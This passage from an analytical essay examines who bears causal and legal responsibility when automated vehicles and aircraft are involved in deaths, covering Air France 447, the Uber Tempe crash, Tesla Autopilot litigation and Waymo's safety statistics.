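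The two courts differed mainly over where that chain begins. If the account starts at 2:10:05, the cause is pilot error, because the aircraft was flyable, the speeds would soon return and a pilot pulled the nose up until it stalled. An account that starts years earlier also includes how the companies and regulators handled the pitot tubes. An Associated Press investigation, recalled in WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026), found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002. European regulators studied the icing incidents and chose not to make replacement compulsory. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. In this longer account, the companies and regulators left unprepared pilots to deal with a known fault, and it was foreseeable that some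 crew would respond badly.

Hart and Honoré's idea of an intervening act supports the longer account, because the copilot did not choose to stall the aircraft and never understood that he had. The words "solely and entirely" are harder to defend. Earlier crews had met the same icing, often failed to apply the procedure and still landed, so the copilot's inputs were a but-for cause of these deaths. The appeal court accepted that the pilots may have made errors, yet the judge said that "nothing can be held against them". That is a reasonable view of the blame they deserve, but it doesn't follow that their actions played no causal part.

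The pilots' union welcomed the ruling and said it would be unacceptable to blame only the crew. The same worry is behind the term "moral crumple zone", which describes an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Both companies have said they will appeal, and Airbus will take its case to France's highest court.

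## What causes the deaths when a driver is supposed to supervise the car?

Unlike an airline pilot, a person who supervises a car's automation usually does so alone and may have had no training beyond an ordinary driving test. The driver also has less time to react. Flight 447 took more than four minutes to reach the sea after its autopilot disconnected, whereas a driver may have two or three seconds to notice that the car isn't going to brake.

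### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber system was driving a Volvo SUV along a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to eventually drive without supervision, at Level 4, but during tests an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road, well away from the nearest crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

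The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified the pedestrian and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
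| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
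| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along her lane. Uber had also not programmed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them.

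The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had designed it to do this in emergencies because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake up to a set limit. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

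The suppressed second is the most shocking detail, but the seconds before it probably mattered more. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres a second) and had roughly 22 metres to go. The system's limit on braking was 7 m/s², and stopping from that speed at that rate takes

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The system therefore could not stop the car in time. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. By a rough calculation, a car that obeyed this limit and began braking at once would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Braking earlier would have made a much larger difference. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her.

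The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its experimental system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the factory system working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that a standard Volvo either stopped before reaching it or slowed down a great deal.

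### The operator and the company

All these safeguards were missing because Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Unlike the crew of Lion Air 610, who were fighting a system that nobody had explained to them, Vasquez only had to see a person in the road and brake. Herzberg's death is therefore a reliance death rather than a case of direct AI action, because a human was in a position to stop the car.

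While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, and looked up for the last time about a second before the impact. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

That description is only partly convincing. The volunteers in Parasuraman's experiment neglected the engine gauges because they had two other tasks to do, whereas watching a television show was not part of the operator's job. Complacency may explain why watching it came to feel safe, but she still broke a rule she knew. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, however, her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was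 looking at a work messaging program on another phone. If so, she was much more like the volunteers, because one work task drew her attention from another. She pleaded guilty, so this account was never tested at trial.

Uber made inattention more likely and then rarely checked for it. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head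 of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing as contributing factors.

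Prosecutors charged only one of these parties. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019), which took the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, reported that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a colleague, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that her one job was to watch the road.

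Uber and Vasquez were probably treated differently partly because little law applied to Uber. Federal standards did not require the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, and Arizona let companies test without applying for permission if a person was on board. But a driver who watches a screen breaks an ordinary traffic law. The term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits Vasquez, because she could have put the phone away. But she had no control over the number of people in the car, the missing alert or the disabled emergency braking, and she was the only one convicted.

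### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla gives its customers a job similar to the one Vasquez did as a trained employee on a fixed route. Its Autopilot system steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, and its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. Tesla says both require a fully attentive driver, so both are supervised automation, or Level 2. Tesla added "Supervised" to FSD's name after car experts and regulators complained that the original name was misleading, according to WTOP News' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

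The first widely known Autopilot death happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A truck turned left across a highway in front of a Model S. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died when the car went under the trailer. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long and use the system on a road with crossing traffic, which Tesla had not designed it for.

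The NTSB then asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether a driver was paying attention. At the time, Tesla relied on a sensor that measured slight forces on the steering wheel. Such a sensor can detect whether someone is holding the wheel, but a driver can do that while looking at a phone, or watch the road without touching the wheel.

NHTSA, the road safety regulator, came to a similar conclusion after studying hundreds of crashes. Its investigation led Tesla to recall about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. When NHTSA closed the investigation the following April, it said that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a feature that drivers could use so freely. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Because some updated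 cars still crashed, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

Calling a driver's lapse "foreseeable misuse" implies that it is the driver's fault and also something the manufacturer should have planned for. If a company can predict that a certain proportion of drivers will stop watching, their inattention is no longer an outside cause that happens to coincide with a fault in the car. Predicting this doesn't excuse the drivers, who may know that they should be watching.

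NHTSA's more recent investigation concerns a different weakness. In March 2026 it upgraded an inquiry into FSD to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3.2 million cars and can lead to a recall. WTOP News reports that the inquiry began with crashes in which FSD failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The driver might be watching as instructed, but if the car gives no sign that its cameras' view is impaired, he has less reason to take over, and he can't see far ahead either. A better check on the driver's attention would not solve this problem. Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should "fail obviously" applies here.

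### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict on supervised driving came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. A young couple was standing beside the Tahoe (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured (Local 10, *Miami federal jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, 2025).

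Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately and was not a defendant, but the jury still had to decide how much of the fault was his.

Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* quotes Tesla's view that the driver, McGee, was "solely at fault" because he was speeding, was reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day, and it said that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. On this account, Autopilot was irrelevant because any car would have kept going while the driver pressed the accelerator.

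The plaintiffs traced the crash back to what McGee believed about the car when he looked away. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that even the name Autopilot showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. The plaintiffs also objected that Tesla let drivers turn the system on where it should not be used. Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports that the jury found Tesla had allowed drivers to use it on roads other than highways. The NTSB had identified the same problem after the Williston crash, nearly two years before the Key Largo crash. Uber's test system, by contrast, would engage only on routes that Uber had mapped.

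On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) gives the figures behind Tesla's bill:

| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
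|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share of the compensation | 33% × $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | About $243 million |
| McGee's share of the compensation | 67% × $129 million | $86.4 million |

Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share, because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability.

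The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of how far the jury thought Tesla had caused the death, because more than four fifths of it is punishment for the company's conduct. If the jury had assigned Tesla the same 33% but thought its conduct merely careless, the company might have had to pay $42.6 million.

The jury's percentages divide up the damages according to how badly each party behaved as well as what each contributed, so the 33% isn't a measurement of causation either. Suppose the plaintiffs are right that the crash would not have happened if Tesla had restricted where Autopilot could operate, and suppose it also would not have happened if McGee had kept his eyes on the road. The lack of restrictions and McGee's inattention are then both full but-for causes, and each would score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale, whereas the jury's percentages have to add up to 100. Nobody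 can check the 33% against the car's data, and another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50%.

The two sides also disagreed about how much Tesla had to pay in punitive damages. According to Michigan Public, they had agreed before the trial to cap these at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla said this meant three times its own share of the compensation. With that share rounded up to $43 million, the cap would be $129 million and Tesla would owe $172 million in total. The plaintiffs said it meant three times the entire compensation of $129 million, or $387 million, so the cap would not reduce the $200 million that the jury awarded.

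Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). In February 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

In a November filing, Tesla again argued that the recklessness of the driver, McGee, and not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs had told the court in September that the jury heard enough evidence to find both that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

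Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned in a brief that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). These arguments bear on how large such awards should be, but they don't help to decide whether Autopilot contributed to this death.

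### The crash in Katy

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped at more than 70 mph down a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a 30 mph speed limit. It crossed a lawn and crashed through the brick wall of a house. Martha Avila, 76, was standing in the front room and died of her injuries.

The driver told the police that he had been using the car's self-driving software. Later that month a Tesla vice-president, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. For several weeks the public had little evidence beyond the claims of the driver and Tesla, who both had a great deal to lose.

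In mid-July the NTSB published preliminary findings from the car's data. According to The Straits Times, they show that the driver engaged FSD and then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. Both claims were true, but the driver's left out the most important fact. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, adds that the brake was never applied and that the driver says he passed out. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, and Avila's family has filed a lawsuit.

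These findings do not yet include a probable cause. Federal law prevents NTSB accident reports from being used as evidence in civil claims for damages over the same accident, so both sides in the lawsuit will have to prove what happened in other ways, such as by presenting the car's data themselves.

The Katy case also shows why first reports need caution. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that it believed involved driver-assistance systems, with about two dozen reported deaths. Such a count can include a crash because a system was on or because someone said it was, but neither shows that the system helped cause the death.

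### What an override settles

Tesla said of both crashes that the driver had his foot on the accelerator. This looks close to decisive in the Katy case, but it did not persuade the Key Largo jury.

Part of the explanation is that pressing the accelerator in a Tesla overrides the system's control of speed, including its braking, but the car can go on steering itself. A driver who presses the pedal while feeling around on the floor for his phone has overridden the system without taking back control of the car. If McGee didn't realise that his foot had cancelled the braking, he experienced the kind of mode confusion that contributed to the Asiana 214 crash. An attentive driver would have coped easily whether or not the car was controlling its own speed.

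It is better to compare the crashes by imagining each without the automation. In Katy, an ordinary car would also have gone through the wall if its driver had fully pressed the accelerator. Unless some further fact emerges, FSD was not even a but-for cause of Avila's death. In Key Largo, the answer depends on what McGee would have done in an ordinary car. The plaintiffs needed the jury to believe that he would have left the phone where it was until he could stop, because nothing else would have been steering. Tesla needed the jury to believe that he would have reached for it anyway, as people did long before Autopilot existed.

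The car's data records where the pedal was and whether Autopilot was on, but not what McGee expected the car to do. His testimony was the most direct evidence of that, and it deserves some caution, because a man who has killed someone has an obvious reason to say he trusted the machine. But Tesla's choice of the name Autopilot and its decision to let the system work on that road support his account, and those facts don't depend on his honesty.

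Hart and Honoré's idea of an intervening act is of limited help here because it applies to free and deliberate acts. McGee chose to reach for the phone but not to run the stop sign, and he seems to have pressed the pedal without thinking about its effect on the brakes. The Katy driver, if he really did pass out, made no choice at all. The lack of an intervening act doesn't shift responsibility to Tesla, because such an act matters only where an earlier cause already has some link to the harm, and the evidence from Katy so far shows no such link. That could change if, for example, later evidence showed that the driver had felt ill and carried on because he expected the car to look after him. His reliance on the car would then be part of the explanation.

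People who think an override settles the matter are usually asking who controlled the car at the moment of impact. That question makes sense for an engineer checking whether the software malfunctioned, and for a company accused of building a car that drives into houses. The jury in Miami instead had to decide whether Tesla's conduct was a legal cause of the harm, which need not be the only cause or the last one, and then divide the fault. A driver's last-second error isn't enough to decide either issue, since almost every reliance death includes one.

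*Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports a trade association's argument that the verdict improperly punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. Taken far enough, the plaintiffs' theory would make a company responsible for every driver who speeds because he trusts his brakes. This is a good objection to holding a manufacturer responsible merely because its product makes people feel safe, but it is weaker if the manufacturer encouraged a false belief about what the car could do, knew that drivers were acting on such beliefs, and could have limited the feature to the roads it was designed for. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of all three. The Eleventh Circuit has to decide only whether the trial was fair and the evidence allowed a reasonable jury to reach this verdict, not whether it would have reached the same one.

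## If driverless cars kill fewer people, does it matter how they kill?

A robotaxi has no supervising driver, so if its software makes a fatal choice, the death is a case of direct AI action. Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States, and its published figures suggest that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. If that is also true of deaths, anyone who judges a technology only by how many people it kills should prefer robotaxis to human drivers, and people who hesitate because they think the pathway matters have to explain why.

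### The record so far

The best-known case of a driverless car harming someone by its own action happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived, but the dragging probably added to her injuries (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

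The first impact might have happened to a human driver too, but the dragging was a different kind of mistake. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive person would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. Cruise later admitted giving a federal regulator a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

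Waymo's cars have been involved in three fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. OODA Loop's *While Waymo not blamed in multi-car wreck, it’s the first fatal collision* calls this the first fatal American collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, so on present evidence none is a case of direct AI action.

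On 16 November 2026 a truck hit a Waymo waiting at a traffic light in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo. Police reported that one person had life-threatening injuries, and Waymo said the truck was going more than 80 mph in a 35 mph zone (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). If that person dies, the number of fatal crashes involving Waymo will rise to four, even though this crash doesn't show how well Waymo's software drives.

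### Waymo's cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company uses police records to estimate how many crashes of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways.

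| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

Most of the counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the standard Poisson method for rare events to Waymo's counts and treating the human rates as exact. The reduction is large even at the unfavourable end of each interval, so chance is not a plausible explanation, though a biased comparison might be.

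Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, which could bias the comparison. Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, human drivers' expected injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the figure for serious injuries in this way.

In a September 2026 post, Waymo claimed that its cars had spared "at least 841 people" from injury. This is the difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes, assuming one injured person per crash. Some crashes injure several people, so the true number could be higher, but 841 is the middle of a range of estimates, not the lower end. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the figure would be about 510.

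The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Teoh and his colleagues read companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

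The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, whereas Waymo claims 90% for injury crashes. The analyses covered different crashes and different years. Waymo also compared its cars with human drivers in the busiest parts of the city, where people crash more, while IIHS used the average for the whole urban area. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's rate 4% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

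IIHS still had to get the mileage from Waymo, because the law does not require companies to report it. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times add that companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify crashes. Cruise's false report supports that concern. Matthew Raifman, who studies these vehicles at Berkeley, thinks they are probably safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

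### What the mileage can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND, explains this difficulty and concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" (abstract reproduced in Bruce Schneier, *AI vs. Human Drivers*).

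Suppose that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of having none in *N* miles is

e^(−*rN*).

If *rN* is 3, this probability is about 5%. A fleet that has driven *N* miles without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, American drivers' rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need

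3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles.

The American rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and nearer 1.1 in early figures for 2025. At those rates, the required distance is between 250 and 273 million miles. With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo's upper bound would be 1.1, about the same as the rate for human drivers.

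But Waymo's record contains two fatal crashes from that period, in San Francisco and Tempe (the Dallas crash came later). That raises the upper bound to 6.3/*N*, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Yet in San Francisco the Waymo was one of several cars that a speeding driver hit from behind, and it seems absurd to count that against its software.

Counting crashes in which a Waymo car was merely present is reasonable if the figures for human drivers include them too. As the law firm Reyes Law points out, a vehicle can be "involved" in a crash simply by being there, and this applies equally to every blameless driver in a fatal pile-up. American fatal crashes involve about one and a half vehicles on average, so human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes roughly 1.7 times per 100 million miles, which is higher than the death rate. Over Waymo's distance, that would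 mean between four and five fatal crashes, compared with Waymo's two. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of two or fewer. The result is encouraging but falls well short of proof, and the national average is only a rough guide because it includes rural roads and freeways.

The other consistent method is to count, for each driver, only the crashes that driver was at fault for. Waymo's number would then be zero, but the human rate would fall too. A company that excluded only its own blameless crashes would overstate its relative safety. This method also requires deciding who was at fault, which the federal crash database does not record, as NBC Bay Area notes. A local television station spent six months collecting police reports on 71 Waymo crashes in the Phoenix area and found that officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of them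 (Boing Boing (2025)).

Involvement figures also include crashes that a car helped cause but wasn't blamed for. A car that brakes for no good reason may cause the driver behind to hit it, and the police will usually blame the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which suggests that odd braking isn't a large hidden source of crashes.

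The rule of three assumes that the rate never changes, but Waymo keeps replacing its software. In the four areas covered by both its December 2025 and June 2026 figures, it drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. Even with no deaths in that time, the upper bound for the more recent software alone would be 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. The three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, are stronger evidence that Waymo saves lives. But by Waymo's definition both fatal crashes should be among those three, and human drivers cause many more serious injuries than deaths, so deaths may not fall in the same proportion.

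### The child in Santa Monica

Another way to judge a driverless car is to ask what a human driver would have done in the same crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

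If that is right, the software probably spared the child a much worse injury. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The comparison is also demanding in one respect, because Waymo compared its car with a driver who was paying full attention, and many real drivers are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

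The weakness is that the comparison depends heavily on the imaginary driver. A car braking at 7 m/s² travels about 3.6 metres while it slows from 17 mph to 6, and about 1.3 metres from 17 mph to 14. The modelled human must therefore have started braking about 2.3 metres later than the Waymo, a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If we halve that delay, the human hits the child at about 11 mph instead of 14.

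The starting speed matters even more. By the same rough calculation, a driver who had seen the double-parked car and the school and had already slowed to 12 mph could react 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo and still stop in time. Modelling both drivers at the same starting speed means making an assumption about human behaviour, namely that a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph there rather than 12.

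Waymo routinely tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, so it did not invent the comparison to excuse this crash. But a company that runs the car, builds the model and decides which results to announce can favour itself in several ways without lying. As with Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, an independent check would help. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the Santa Monica crash and could provide one using the car's data.

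### Deploying as soon as deaths fall

Suppose deaths do fall roughly in line with serious injuries. Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compares them to a drug that works so well in a trial that doctors stop giving anyone the placebo. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and on this view every year of delay means deaths that driverless cars would have prevented.

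In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves asked how much safer driverless cars should be than human drivers before governments allow them. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the technology improved. In nearly all of them, allowing the cars early saved more lives in the short term. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

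The early policy does so well partly because cars already on the road can improve sooner, so the result also depends on public reaction. One crash that killed nobody was enough to end Cruise. If an early death turned people against the technology and delayed it by ten years, waiting for a better car could save more lives. Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths therefore has a practical reason for caution.

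Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a more guarded position in the same year. It proposed that, as a minimum, governments should license automated systems only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, a requirement now known as positive risk balance. It also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations and said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. If a system protected its passengers by steering into pedestrians, the carmaker could not defend it merely by showing that total deaths had fallen.

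### Different victims, without their consent

A safer fleet reduces total deaths but also kills some people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers would kill 100 people in a city next year and driverless cars would kill 20, including 5 who would have died anyway. The driverless cars then save 95 people and kill 15 who would otherwise be alive. The families of those 15 can truthfully say that the change to driverless cars was a but-for cause of the death.

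The usual reply is that nobody knows beforehand who will be among the 15. If everyone's risk has fallen by four fifths, everyone has a reason to prefer the driverless cars, including the people they will kill. I think this reply works for risks that are spread evenly, but it fails if the change moves danger from one group to another. Early airbags saved many adults but killed some children in front seats. Even though fewer people died overall, regulators and manufacturers changed the design and told parents to put children in the back. Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point, since it reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

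Consent is harder to deal with. A co-author of a forthcoming book on driverless cars, also quoted by Schneier, says that regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused so many deaths. He adds that a drug company could not excuse the deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. His second claim misdescribes drug trials. Researchers compare deaths among patients who receive a drug with deaths among those who don't, and a cancer drug can be a great success even if many patients in the trial die.

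Unlike people in a drug trial, pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a test when they share the road with experimental software. They have not agreed to share it with teenagers or tired lorry drivers either, but we accept those risks because most of us impose similar risks on others and because elected governments set the rules. A robotaxi company imposes a risk for profit, sometimes with little local say. Marni Von Wilpert, a San Diego council member, told the Los Angeles Times, "We didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming." Her complaint is a good reason to give cities notice and a voice, but a poor reason to keep a more dangerous kind of driving, since pedestrians have not consented to that either.

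### When every car makes the same mistake

Waymo's robotaxis share the same weaknesses, as did the Airbus A320s that needed a software fix in 2025, so if one car mishandles a situation, they may all mishandle it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Nobody was hurt, but California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, for the second time since launching it in 2025 (Los Angeles Times (2026), *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

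Two fleets can have the same average number of deaths but very different risks. If one has a 1% chance each day of killing one person and the other has a 0.01% chance of killing a hundred, both kill 3.65 people a year on average. The second would probably go decades without a death and look safe during that time. Failures shared across a fleet also weaken the statistics, because the rule of three assumes that deaths occur independently. Waymo's good record also provides no evidence about freeways, which its comparison excludes.

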